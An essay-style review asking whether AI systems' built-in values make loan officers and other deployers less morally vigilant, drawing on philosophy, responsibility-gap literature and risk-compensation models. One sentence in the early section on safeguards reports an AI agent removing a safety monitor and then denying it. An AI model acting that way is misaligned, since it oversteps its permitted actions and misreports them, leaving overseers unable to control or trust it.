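# Does building values into AI reduce the moral vigilance of the humans who deploy it?

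## What it means to build values into AI and to stay morally vigilant

Built-in values are the ethical dispositions and limits that developers give an artificial intelligence (AI) system through training, written principles or filters. They are why a chatbot declines to help with a bioweapon or points out that a plan would hurt someone. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system and decides what it is for, can see this behaviour and read the developer's account of it. People who see an AI behave well may then check and question it less and feel less responsible for its results, which would undo part of the safety gained.

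Suppose two loan officers at a lender read every refusal of a personal loan before the letter goes out. The lender then buys an AI model that the vendor advertises as fair. The model ignores ethnicity and sex, declines any instruction to use them, and comes with published test results. Six months later the officers have stopped reading refusals, although nobody told them to. The model works exactly as it did in the vendor's tests, but nobody at the lender has noticed that it turns down applicants with gaps in their employment record, many of them parents or carers who have just gone back to work.

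Applicants may still be better off than before if the officers used to make worse mistakes. The officers might also have stopped reading for reasons unrelated to the word "fair", such as a backlog of files or months without an obvious error from the model. The case is relevant to built-in values only if the model's visible values were part of the reason they stopped.

### How values get into a model, and what the deployer sees of them

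Much of the work of building values into AI happens during training. People compare pairs of answers from a language model (an AI that produces text and, increasingly, carries out tasks on a computer), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the ones they preferred more likely. If they prefer a polite refusal to a recipe for poison, for example, training builds some of that judgement into the model.

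Developers also write their intentions down. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its model Claude, and lists several Claude models among its contributors. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), Anthropic uses the text directly in training to produce synthetic examples and rank responses. The constitution mostly sets out principles for the model to reason from, with a few hard constraints such as the ban on help with bioweapons.

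OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which the company rewrote in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads these values as rules of action, whereas Anthropic's text emphasises character, and he thinks the contrast has widened.

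A filter is a program separate from the model that screens requests or answers and blocks some of them. Developers differ in how much control over filtering they give customers. Google lets customers building on its Gemini models adjust the thresholds for harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content, but it always blocks certain core harms. Ao and Wu (2026) make this comparison in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, an economic model of people choosing between AI systems with and without moral limits. They call an AI "moral" if it rules out certain actions, whether or not it has preferences of its own. "Built-in values" has the same meaning here.

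A deployer can change a good deal of this. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, in its October 2025 version, a year before the rewrite, ranks instructions by authority. Root rules, which nobody outside OpenAI can override, come first, followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, instructions from developers (OpenAI's word for customers who build on its models), instructions from users, and guidelines that context can override. Mowshowitz found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged in the new version, although the rule on controlling side effects moved from the root level to one that users can override. If our lender built its own tool on such a model, it would therefore help decide how the model behaves. If it told the model to give heavy weight to unbroken employment, the model would probably comply, since OpenAI wants developers' instructions followed except in specific categories that call for a refusal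 or a limited answer.

The deployer sees only signs of a model's values: its refusals in daily use, its marketing, and its system card, a developer's report on its tests of the model. Marketing can reduce a long list of conditions to the word "fair" or "responsible". System cards give more detail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for example, has sections on jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its limits), obeying restrictions, respecting warnings and avoiding deception of users. These results are useful, but good scores on all of them would not show whether one lender's refusals are just. OpenAI also notes that developers may not know what OpenAI's own system messages contain, and may not receive the hidden reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Under the emerging Agent2Agent protocol, an AI agent has to publish a card with its identity, provider, version and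 capabilities, but as Ao and Wu point out, this disclosure does not certify the limits on the agent's behaviour.

### The model as one safeguard among several

A deployer who treats the built-in values as sufficient trusts them more than the developers do. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI called it "just one component of our overall safety strategy", alongside usage policies, testing and monitoring, and added that a model's behaviour alone cannot address every risk. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* described the document as a target for its models' behaviour and warned that it is "not a claim that our models already behave this way perfectly". Constantin quotes OpenAI's statement, issued with the October 2026 rewrite, that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and recalls that a week earlier the company had disclosed that one of its agents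 removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out a "defense in depth" with four layers: the model's alignment, sandboxing (running a model in a closed environment), safeguards that block requests or outputs, and monitoring. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a comparable arrangement, which includes usage policies and a programme in which outside experts on subjects including terrorism and child safety help test the model's responses to difficult prompts.

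The current Spec also assumes that people are watching. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the rewrite, OpenAI says it wants models to use good judgement while "remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". According to Mowshowitz, a new section requires the model to support oversight, correction and shutdown. It also requires the model to flag any evidence that oversight has broken down, which is of little use if nobody reads the flags.

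Most of these layers belong to the developer and are designed to prevent misuse and catch models that don't behave as intended. Our lender's problem with carers falls outside both categories because the policy looks lawful and is carried out faithfully. The lender's own staff are best placed to see what is wrong with it.

### Moral vigilance as four acts

Moral vigilance is the human work of noticing an ethical problem, questioning it, checking it and being ready to stop. Researchers can count observable signs of all four. For example, a loan officer who uses an AI model notices a problem when she remarks, unprompted, that many of the week's refusals went to people returning from parental leave. She questions it when she asks her manager or the vendor for the reason. She checks it when she compares the refused applicants' files with those of applicants who got a loan. She stops when she holds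 back the refusal letter, overrides the model's recommendation or gets someone to switch the model off.

People's actions are better evidence of moral vigilance than their attitudes, because a person can distrust a system and still sign whatever it produces. Noticing a problem is also separate from intervening, since people can notice a problem and let it pass. A fall in overrides proves little by itself, because a better model makes fewer mistakes that need overriding.

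The officer in this example is an overseer, a person who watches an AI system at work and can approve, correct or stop it. The deployer decides whether overseers have the time, information and authority to do this, and even a conscientious officer can't check much with forty seconds per file.

Moral vigilance also differs from technical checking. In *Disentangling AI Alignment*, the philosopher Kevin Baum (2025) distinguishes an AI's safety from its ethicality. Safety depends on how robust the system is against harmful malfunctions in foreseeable and intended uses, while ethicality depends on how far its behaviour agrees with a given moral standard. A system can do well on safety and badly on ethicality. In one of Baum's thought experiments, two countries fight a war for purely economic motives, using autonomous weapons that almost always comply with international law. An engineer who inspected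 the weapons would find nothing to repair, even though the war is unjust.

At the lender, a technical check tests whether the model read the payslip correctly and applied the policy as written. Moral vigilance also means questioning the policy itself and its purpose. The two overlap when, for instance, the model misreads payslips mainly from one group of applicants. The word "fair" also leaves out details that Baum's definitions include. Baum counts a system as "sufficiently" ethical if a sufficient proportion of its behaviour meets the standard across a sufficient range of situations. A lender would therefore need to ask which standard the vendor used, what proportion of decisions met it, and whether the tests covered people like its own customers.

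### Six routes by which vigilance might weaken

Built-in values could weaken these acts in at least six ways. Most of them could lead officers to open fewer files, so a drop in that number alone would not be enough to tell them apart.

*Risk compensation* means using a system more dangerously because someone has made it safer. The lender, reassured, lets the model decide large mortgages that people used to decide. Its officers may check each file as carefully as ever, so the sign of risk compensation is a change in what the lender uses the model for. *Crowding out* means doing less safety or moral work oneself because someone or something else now does it, as when the lender cancels its yearly fairness audit because the vendor has run one. The lender makes this cut when it buys the model, before the model has much of a record, and keeps doing work the vendor never claimed to do, such as fraud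 checks. If the lender learned that the vendor's audit did not cover its customers, it should resume its own.

*Automation complacency* means gradually checking an automated system less because it usually works. For example, an officer who read every refusal in January reads one in twenty by June. A model with the same record and no advertised values would produce the same decline, and a conspicuous mistake should reverse it for a while. *Moral deskilling*, the loss of the ability to judge ethical questions through lack of practice, is slower and harder to undo. After some years, the officers can no longer recognise a discriminatory refusal. A researcher could test for deskilling by taking the model away, giving the officers time and a reason to look, and counting how many planted problems they find. Officers who had only become complacent should recover their earlier performance on this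 test, but deskilled officers would not.

*Moral licensing* means behaving less morally after having behaved, or been seen to behave, morally. For example, a manager who chose the fair model over a cheaper rival then feels free to approve a harsher way of collecting debts. The lapse can occur in work that doesn't involve the AI, and it should be larger in the manager who chose the model than in a successor who inherited it. *Responsibility shifting* means feeling or appearing less responsible for an outcome because another agent took part in it. For example, an officer thinks a refusal is harsh but signs it anyway and tells the applicant that the computer decided. Her failure to act on a problem she noticed is a sign of responsibility shifting, as is her answer when asked who is to blame. She should be more likely to act if hers is the only name on the letter.

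Some of these routes don't require built-in values. Any reliable machine can cause complacency or deskilling, and people can shift responsibility onto a spreadsheet. Findings about complacency therefore apply to built-in values only to the extent that visible values make people relax sooner, or more, than the machine's record would. Licensing does require values, because something has to count as a good deed. Ao and Wu study a separate mechanism, in which selfish people become more common because they can exploit the users of moral AI. They distinguish it from any erosion of morals within a person, and it is not one of the six routes.

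### What a direct test would look like

A direct test would hold the task and the AI's performance constant, vary only what people see of its values, and measure what they do. Suppose several hundred loan officers each review the same 200 applications with the same prerecorded AI recommendations. A randomly chosen half first see a statement of the model's values, a summary of its fairness tests and a few examples of it refusing improper requests. The other half see material of equal length about the model's speed and file formats. Both groups see the same accuracy figure, because people might otherwise take "ethical" to mean "competent". The refusals must appear only in the introduction, because refusals during the task would make the AI's performance differ between the groups.

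Among the 200 recommendations the researchers plant two sorts of fault: moral problems, such as a refusal that rests on parental leave, and technical errors, such as an income with a digit missing. Let M₁ and M₀ be the shares of moral problems that officers catch with and without the visible values, and T₁ and T₀ the corresponding shares of technical errors. The effect on moral vigilance is M₁ − M₀. The part of it that is peculiar to moral matters is

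(M₁ − M₀) − (T₁ − T₀).

To use made-up numbers, if officers catch 45% of the moral problems instead of 60%, and 55% of the technical errors instead of 60%, the visible values have reduced moral vigilance by 15 points. Five of those points look like a general decline in vigilance, and the other ten are specific to ethics. The researchers would also log queries, files opened and time spent to see which of the four acts declined.

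M₁ could instead exceed M₀, because a model that explains why it declines something may remind an officer that there is an ethical question. In a passage of the current Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI wants the model to raise overlooked consequences and "help the user reflect".

Even a well-run version of this experiment would mostly test overseers. Managers decide whether to cancel a deployer's audit or give the model riskier loans, and those decisions take months to show. To study them, researchers would have to randomise whole branches or firms, which is expensive and requires companies to agree.

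No known study has varied an AI's visible values and measured the moral vigilance of the people who deploy it, so the evidence is mostly indirect. It comes from philosophical argument, formal models, older safety technologies, laboratory tasks, usage records and research on organisations. Most of this work varies something else, such as how reliable a machine is or whether a machine is involved at all. It can show that a mechanism exists and how strong it is in the setting studied. How strong the mechanism would remain if only the AI's visible values changed is a matter of judgement.

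## Whether less human scrutiny matters if the AI behaves well

The simplest reply is that less human vigilance may be a good trade for a well-behaved model. Moral vigilance takes time, and people are often bad at it. If the model prevents more harm than the loan officers used to, applicants are better off even if the officers are now less vigilant. Whether this reply works depends largely on how much of the possible harm the model's built-in values cover.

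### When the trade pays

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of a lender's loan decisions will harm someone unless somebody steps in. Before the lender bought an AI model, its officers caught 60 of them. The model now stops 90% of the harmful decisions that its values cover, such as refusals based on ethnicity. The officers have relaxed and catch only 10% of all the harmful decisions it lets through.

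If the model's values cover every kind of harm, the model stops 90 cases, the officers catch one of the remaining ten, and nine get through. That is far better than 40. Now let q be the share of harmful cases that the values don't cover, such as the refusals of carers. The model then leaves 10 + 90q cases, and the officers miss nine-tenths of them, so the number that get through is

0.9 × (10 + 90q) = 9 + 81q.

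This exceeds 40 when q is above 31/81, or about 38%. Below that, the model and the inattentive officers together let through less harm than attentive officers did alone.

Even fewer harmful cases would get through if the officers relaxed less. If they stayed as vigilant as before, 4 + 36q would get through. If they relaxed only on covered cases, catching 10% of those the model misses but still 60% of the uncovered ones, 9 + 31q would get through. The table gives the rounded number of harmful cases that get through under each assumption.

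| Share of harm not covered (q) | Officers relax everywhere | Officers relax only on covered harms | Officers don't relax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| 20% | 25 | 15 | 11 |
| 40% | 41 | 21 | 18 |
| 60% | 58 | 28 | 26 |

If the model doesn't cover a fifth of the harm, the lender still improves on the old figure of 40, but by only about half as much as it could have. Ten of the 14 extra cases occur because the officers stopped looking for harms that the model would not have prevented.

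The calculation treats all harms as equally severe. If the uncovered harms are three times as bad as the rest, the break-even value of q drops from 38% to about 17%. The calculation also assumes that the officers' catches are independent of the model's, so that they find the same share of whatever the model misses. The covered cases that the model misses may be hard ones that the officers would miss too, but this would affect at most ten cases.

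How well the officers spotted the uncovered harms before matters more. Few loan officers may ever have asked what happened to carers, for example. If they caught only 20% of the uncovered harms and 60% of the others, they had little vigilance to lose, and break-even rises to about 76%.

### Losing the practice of moral judgement

Several philosophers think that people lose something even if AI reduces harm. In *The Future of Military Virtue*, Vallor (2013) expects moral deskilling even if autonomous weapons one day judge when to use lethal force without anger, bias or fear, and with fewer errors than the best-trained soldiers.

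Her argument starts from Aristotle's view that virtues such as honesty are habits acquired through practice. Someone who practises telling the truth gradually learns whom to tell, when and how. Virtue requires this practical skill, but also requires using it reliably and for the right reasons. Soldiers practise by deciding whom to target, when, and with how much force. If machines take over these decisions, soldiers lose the skill or never acquire it, because they no longer get the practice.

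Vallor considers this a loss in itself. She compares it to the decline of handicraft, which many people regret even when machines make equally good products, and she thinks moral skill is worth far more. She also argues that ideals of military virtue keep soldiers within the moral community, which encourages restraint in war and helps a society live in peace afterwards. The comparison with handicraft will not persuade someone who judges arrangements only by the harm they cause.

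Her point about supervision should worry that person too. Vallor argues that an overseer needs expertise in a kind of decision to deserve a veto over it, and that this expertise comes from making such decisions repeatedly, learning from mistakes and being corrected by experts. After years of automation, nobody will have had this training. She doubts that rules of engagement or "advance commitments to 'human values'" can prevent disaster if nobody can apply them expertly. The catch rate of the lender's officers could then stay low long after someone discovered a gap in the model's values.

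The argument is weaker if people can learn moral judgement without practice. The Australian National University's *Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence*, an undated research plan by a team under Seth Lazar and Claire Benn, acknowledges that people might acquire it purely intellectually. The team expected to argue the opposite, since a person who has seen few cases is unlikely to notice what matters morally in a new one. That seems right to me in the carers' case, where an officer who has talked to parents going back to work will probably spot the problem sooner than one who has only read a fairness policy.

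Even so, Vallor's argument doesn't establish how fast the skill fades. She says that whether a given technology deskills people is an empirical question. Officers who judged thousands of files before they had the model might keep their skill for years, while a recruit who has only approved the model's recommendations may never develop it. The skill loss that researchers have measured among doctors, discussed below, is clinical rather than moral.

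### Becoming the recipient of good decisions

In *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, Danaher is concerned with people's willingness to act as well as their ability. A moral agent can take responsibility for what she does. A moral patient is a being whose welfare matters morally and who receives benefits or harms. Humans are both, but Danaher thinks either side can become more prominent, and he compares agency to a muscle that wastes away without exercise.

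Danaher's argument has two premises. The first is that anything that suppresses moral agency threatens some of our civilisation's foundational values, because liberal rights and democratic government presuppose people who can act as moral agents. The second is that current and future trends in robotics and AI will suppress moral agency. He concludes that these trends threaten those values, even if the machines do no harm. His satirical illustration is the film *Wall-E*, in which robots care for humans so well that the humans no longer direct their own lives.

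Danaher supports the premise about AI with three trends: machines replace workers, governments rely on algorithms, and people leave personal decisions to digital assistants. His example from government resembles our lender's case. An official follows an algorithm's recommendation to refuse someone welfare on suspicion of fraud. If she neither understands the reasons nor feels able to challenge them, Danaher says, she is "little more than a 'rubber stamp'". She still formally makes the decision, but exercises hardly any moral judgement.

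Danaher concedes that people who lose agency in one area may gain it in another, since someone freed from a miserable job can turn to something more important. His argument therefore works only if the other major outlets for agency shrink too. Chan (2020), in *The rise of artificial intelligence and the crisis of moral passivity*, replies that Danaher must also support two assumptions: that AI will be friendly or neutral, and that most people will succumb to relying on it. The dispute about built-in values is roughly over the second assumption. Danaher's conclusion concerns a threat to civilisation, so it would follow only if deployers in many fields reacted as the lender's two inattentive officers did.

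Kaas (2024) argues in *The perfect technological storm* that AI makes people vulnerable to "moral complacency", a state in which they abdicate responsibility for decisions and behaviour that result from using it. He attributes this to three problems together: people can't see how the machine works, they trust it too much, and they find it hard to say who is responsible. He assumes that machines are very good at calculation but lack the ethical commitment that human judgement involves.

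Built-in values probably affect these problems differently. The officer can learn from a published constitution what the developer was aiming for, which reduces the opacity a little, but she can't learn from it why the model turned down a particular applicant. Seeing the model refuse improper requests gives her another reason to trust it, and she may extend that trust to a lending policy the vendor never examined. A vendor's promise of fairness can also make it seem that the vendor has taken over the lender's duty to be fair.

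In *Moral Enquiry Meets Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Mensch and Ochasi make a related argument using the psychologist Albert Bandura's idea of moral disengagement, in which people suspend their moral standards without giving them up. They suggest that AI may prompt people to justify harm by its benefits, pass on responsibility, ignore consequences or dehumanise those affected. An officer might reason, for instance, that one harsh refusal is excusable because the model prevents so much discrimination. Their case, like Kaas's, is conceptual, so neither work shows how often this happens.

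### Responsibility without control

The literature on the difficulty of saying who is responsible largely goes back to Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had suitable control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose otherwise. This principle works well enough for ordinary machines. The operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do, and she accepts responsibility for the result by switching it on. If the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes, the manufacturer is responsible.

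A machine that learns while in use breaks this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation, and the building's staff did not tell it to do so. Nobody had enough control over the lift to be fairly blamed. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap and expects it to widen, because he thinks society will not give up such machines.

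His argument applies less well to a model that stays fixed after the vendor releases it. The lender can test such a model before using it and decide what to use it for. The officers still can't inspect its reasons as they could read a rule in a manual, so some of the difficulty remains. But a lender that chose the model, wrote the instructions and never looked at the refusals had plenty of control that it failed to use.

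Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), thinks that Matthias's problem is misdescribed and that too many people are responsible rather than too few. He relies on a weaker notion than blame, by which people are morally answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. A lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck owes the family an explanation, and would insult them by calling it none of his business. When an autonomous lorry kills someone, Kiener considers the many people who helped bring this about, including software engineers, testers, regulators and users.

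By this standard the officers, their manager and the vendor could all owe an answer to a carer who was refused, and none of them could use the excuse that the computer decided. But it may still happen that nobody checks, because each can assume that another is doing it. The experiments discussed later address how responsible people feel when they share a task with an AI.

In practice, people often do find someone to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how people hold the human nearest to an automated system responsible, even if that person had little control over it. The title compares the operator, who takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

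Her main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and misleading readings led the operators to shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe but kept the reactor running. Newspapers nevertheless blamed human error. The presidential commission also found systemic problems, but wrote that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

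Elish's argument is a reason not to treat a human signature as proof of human scrutiny. If a lender gives a loan officer forty seconds per file and then blames her for a discriminatory refusal, it has someone to punish but not much more vigilance. An AI with a reputation for good values could make this worse, because people who believe the model is fair will look for the fault in the person working with it.

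### Dividing moral work

The most persuasive reply, I think, is that people divide moral labour all the time. A patient relies on a hospital's ethics committee, and a shopper relies on food inspectors instead of visiting the slaughterhouse. Few of us would call either morally lazy. Specialists can be better at this work, and everyone else gains time for duties they can't delegate. The Australian National University's plan makes a similar point about AI, that a society can keep its collective moral competence without humans making every morally loaded decision, provided it doesn't rely too much on automation.

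Such a division works only if the lender and its officers know which harms the model covers. In the calculation, officers who relax only on those harms never let through more than the original 40 cases, whatever the value of q. At 40% uncovered, they let through 21, compared with 41 if they relax everywhere. A lender that knows what the model covers could therefore leave ethnic discrimination largely to it and ask officers to concentrate on employment gaps.

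People may also apply the skills they no longer need for routine cases to harder ones. *Rituals and Machines* (2019) explains that Vallor, in her later work, welcomes robot carers if they take over tasks that overburden human carers and leave them more time to care for patients. She objects when robots replace the caring itself, because carers learn to comfort people by doing it. Similarly, officers who no longer read hundreds of straightforward refusals could spend an hour with an applicant whose circumstances fit none of the categories.

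The Australian plan, however, uses the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's "ironies of automation" (1983) to identify a problem with this hope. Lazar, Benn and colleagues point out that people learn to handle unusual cases by working through simple ones. An AI that handles the simple cases leaves humans with the work that demands the most expertise, while taking away the practice they need to acquire it. The lender may need to give new officers some easy files that the model could have handled.

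They also expect moral norms to change, while AI systems trained on past data tend to reproduce past values. A developer can update its model, as OpenAI did with its Model Spec in October 2026, but somebody has to notice that an update is needed. In the calculation, q can therefore grow even if the model stays the same. If q rises from 20% to 40% and the officers have relaxed their scrutiny everywhere, the number of harmful cases rises from 25 to 41, and the lender loses its gain even though the vendor's tests show no fault.

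### An AI that raises the question

An AI need not take moral work away from people. Vallor herself suggests systems that show soldiers the morally important features of a battlefield, or give them feedback on how well their habits fit norms of honour and restraint. A lending model could likewise show the loan officer that a policy will exclude many returning parents, then leave the decision to her. This would give her practice in moral judgment, as long as she thinks about the warning and doesn't simply obey it.

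People sometimes change their moral judgements after reading an AI's arguments. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), younger and older adults judged moral dilemmas and then read counterarguments written by a language model. More than 30% of participants completely reversed a judgement. The study had no comparison group that read human counterarguments, so the reversals may have been due to the arguments themselves rather than to the fact that an AI supplied them. A reversal is also weak evidence that someone's judgement improved, because the person may have noticed an overlooked consideration or may have been swayed by fluent writing.

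*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) is closer to the case of built-in values. Its two preregistered studies tested whether language models programmed with a moral outlook can shift people's moral inclinations, whether the shift lasts, and whether it extends to opinions on real policies. As the title indicates, they found that such models can change people's morality. If so, a model's values might sharpen an officer's sense of fairness, but they might also make it so similar to the model's that she overlooks the same things. She would then no longer catch problems independently of the model, and she would be least useful on the harms its values don't cover.

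*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, describes such deference in ordinary use. Some users repeatedly ask an AI whether they are doing the right thing. The AI tells them what they "should" and "must" do about money, dating or careers, and they often adopt its standards without moral reasoning of their own. These users are private individuals who asked for a verdict, so they are a poor guide to how often loan officers would do the same.

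Behaviour may be harder to change than opinion. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) randomly assigned participants to discuss a decision with a chatbot, discuss it with another participant, or receive no advice. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither the AI's advice nor the human's changed what they did when the decision had real incentives. This is weak evidence against both the fear that people will do whatever an AI recommends and the hope that a thoughtful AI will make them act better. However, the participants received advice on their own choices, whereas an overseer has to judge a choice the AI has already made.

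### What the worry needs from the facts

The practical worry holds only if human scrutiny falls a lot, and falls for the harms that the AI's values don't cover. The drop from 60% to 10% was invented. If the officers still caught 50% of the harm the model left, the lender would be better off than before unless the model's values failed to cover more than about 78% of the harm. If the values don't cover half of the harm, officers who have relaxed about the other half still need to catch about 29% of the uncovered cases for the lender to do no worse than it did without the model. Vallor's and Danaher's claims about the value of moral agency don't depend on which harms people stop looking for, since people lose practice in either case.

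To find out whether reduced scrutiny matters in practice, researchers would have to count the harms that the AI's values cover separately from those they don't. Override rates alone may not show the difference, because an officer who has sensibly stopped checking for ethnic discrimination may override the model as often as one who has stopped noticing carers.

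## Models of how people respond when a system is made safer

In the lender example, we assumed that the officers went from catching 60% of harmful decisions to catching 10%. Economists try to derive such a change by modeling what someone wants and what they would give up with each choice, then working out how that person would act if the system were safer. Most of this work is about companies racing to develop AI, and about catastrophes rather than unfair loans, but some of the reasoning fits a lender quite well.

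### One lab deciding how far to go

The economist Philip Trammell published a simple model of risk compensation in 2024. An AI lab chooses C, which stands for how capable its system is and how widely the lab deploys it. Other people have already done an amount of safety work, S, which the lab takes as given. The system then either causes a catastrophe or turns out to be safe, and the probability of survival is

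P = e^(−C/S).

Survival is certain if C is zero and becomes less likely as C grows, but safety work slows the decline. The chance of survival is 37% when C equals S and 14% when C is twice S.

The lab gets nothing from a catastrophe and C + k from survival. Here k is the value the lab places on life without the system, compared with catastrophe. A positive k means that the lab would rather have no system than a catastrophe, which is presumably the usual case. A negative k means that it considers life without the system even worse. Trammell measures capability by its benefit to the lab, so each unit of C adds one unit to the payoff by definition. The lab therefore maximises

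e^(−C/S) × (C + k).

Setting the derivative with respect to C to zero gives

e^(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S] = 0, so C = S − k.

This holds when S is greater than k. If S is smaller than a positive k, the lab releases nothing. Putting the optimal C back into the survival formula gives

P = e^(−(1 − k/S)).

With k = 0, survival stays at 0.37 regardless of the amount of safety work. With k = 1, doubling S from 2 to 4 leads the lab to raise C from 1 to 3, and survival falls from 0.61 to 0.47. If the lab had left C at 1, survival would have risen to 0.78. With k = −1, the same doubling of S leads the lab to raise C from 3 to 5, and survival rises from 0.22 to 0.29.

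The lab adds capability until the next small step would raise its payoff by the same proportion as it lowers the chance of survival. The proportional gain is 1/(C + k) and the proportional loss is 1/S. Doubling S halves the loss, so the lab keeps adding capability until the gain has halved too, which happens when C + k has doubled. If k is zero, C doubles along with S and the chance of survival stays the same. Suppose instead that C + k rises from 2 to 4. If k is 1, C triples from 1 to 3. If k is −1, C rises from 3 to 5, an increase of only two-thirds.

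A lab that values the world as it is has good reason to be cautious while the system is dangerous, and safety work removes that reason. The effect is smaller for a lab that thinks life without AI is worse than catastrophe, because it was less cautious to begin with.

Accepting the extra risk is rational for the lab. With k = 1, doubling S raises its expected payoff from 1.21 to 1.89, even though catastrophe becomes more likely. Trammell compares safety work to a cut in the price of capability, because if S doubles, the lab can have twice the capability at the old level of risk. That won't necessarily lead the lab to choose more safety, just as making carrots cheaper won't necessarily lead people to buy more potatoes. He gives flight as a historical example. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, and there would be fewer crashes.

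### Is anyone holding back?

A reader of Trammell's argument objected that it depends on "meaningful restraint". Labs can speed up in response to safety work only if worries about safety are slowing them down, and the reader doubted that they were. If every lab is already going as fast as it can, safety work simply makes the world safer.

Trammell's model can accommodate this. Suppose there is a ceiling on C, beyond which more capability would bring the lab no benefit even if it were harmless. Once S is large enough for the lab to reach the ceiling, more safety work can't induce it to raise C any further. The table gives the probability of survival with k = 1, and the last column adds a ceiling of 3.

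| Safety work (S) | C stays at 1 | Lab chooses C freely | Lab chooses C up to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| 12 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.78 |

With the ceiling, survival falls and then recovers, but it gets back to 0.61 only once safety work has tripled from 2 to 6.

Trammell agreed that there was little restraint at the time, so compensation was probably weak. He expected this to change once labs could build systems that offered enormous benefits along with large risks, because a lab would then stop well short of what it could do. There are some signs of such a change. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slower development of AI capabilities, to give safety research and institutions time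 to catch up, and that the heads of several rival companies voiced support. If a company does slow down for this reason, progress in safety should lead it to speed up again. That would be risk compensation in Trammell's sense, although people who favour slowing down would say they had always intended development to speed up once safety improved.

Restraint is easier to see in a deployer, such as a lender that still reserves mortgage decisions for its officers. A lender that already lets the AI decide everything has no more decisions to hand over. It can still stop checking the AI's decisions, but Trammell's equations don't cover that response.

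### What else the result depends on

The formula e^(−C/S) assumes that the benefit of safety work depends on capability. Raising S from 2 to 4 adds 17 percentage points to the chance of survival at a capability of 1, and 25 points at a capability of 3. Because the gain is larger for the riskier system, that system becomes more attractive by comparison. Trammell therefore recommends, other things being equal, work that greatly improves the safety of the system a lab was going to release anyway and does less for the one it was afraid to release. A vendor would be following this advice if it improved its AI's handling of small loans and said plainly that it had not tested mortgages.

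In the model, the lab chooses after the safety work is done. If it had to choose first, nothing could offset the gain. Real developers and deployers fall between these two cases because they adjust after a delay, and the risk is lower until they do. The delay also makes compensation easy to miss, since a six-month study may end before the lender has changed its mortgage policy.

Trammell shows that a lab can consistently overestimate its system's safety without changing the direction of the effect. The outcome is worse if a safety improvement raises the lab's confidence by more than it raises safety. For example, if k = 0 and the true S is 2, but publicity convinces the lab that S has risen to 4, the lab raises C from 2 to 4 and survival drops from 0.37 to 0.14. Visible values could cause the same overconfidence in a deployer who reads too much into the word "fair". Tests that expose a system's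 dangers should have the opposite effect, and Trammell suggests them as a form of safety effort less prone to compensation.

The model leaves out crowding out altogether, because the lab does no safety work of its own that it could cut.

### Adding rivals

Competition gives a firm another reason to use up a safety gain. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe analysed this in their safety-performance tradeoff model of August 2022. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version with Trager, introduces the model by imagining that researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems with human values, and that every company and government learns about it. The group then asks why the systems on the market could be as risky as before several years later.

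At each level of performance, there is a limit to how safe a firm can be. The breakthrough raises that limit, so a firm can keep its performance and be safer, or accept more risk and perform better. Its rivals have the same choice, and a firm that keeps its performance the same may lose the market to one that improves. A disaster would also harm people outside the firm that caused it. Competition can therefore eliminate the entire benefit of the breakthrough.

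This model also limits how far firms can offset a safety gain. Firms that give little weight to safety may already find better performance prohibitively expensive, so they can't use a safety gain to push performance further. Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety improvements may be most useful when companies are not safety-conscious. Among more careful companies, small improvements may encourage recklessness, and only very large ones are sure to reduce the total risk.

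Modeling Cooperation considers it "highly unlikely" in practice that a safety improvement would raise total risk. In the tradeoff model, this requires an improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular rule for who wins the race. Trammell gets the same result without any rivals, but his formula also assumes that safety work is effective at every level of capability. How plausible this assumption is depends on the improvement. An AI that refuses to use an applicant's ethnicity can do so for mortgages as well as for small loans, but a training method that worked on last year's AI may not work on a much more capable one.

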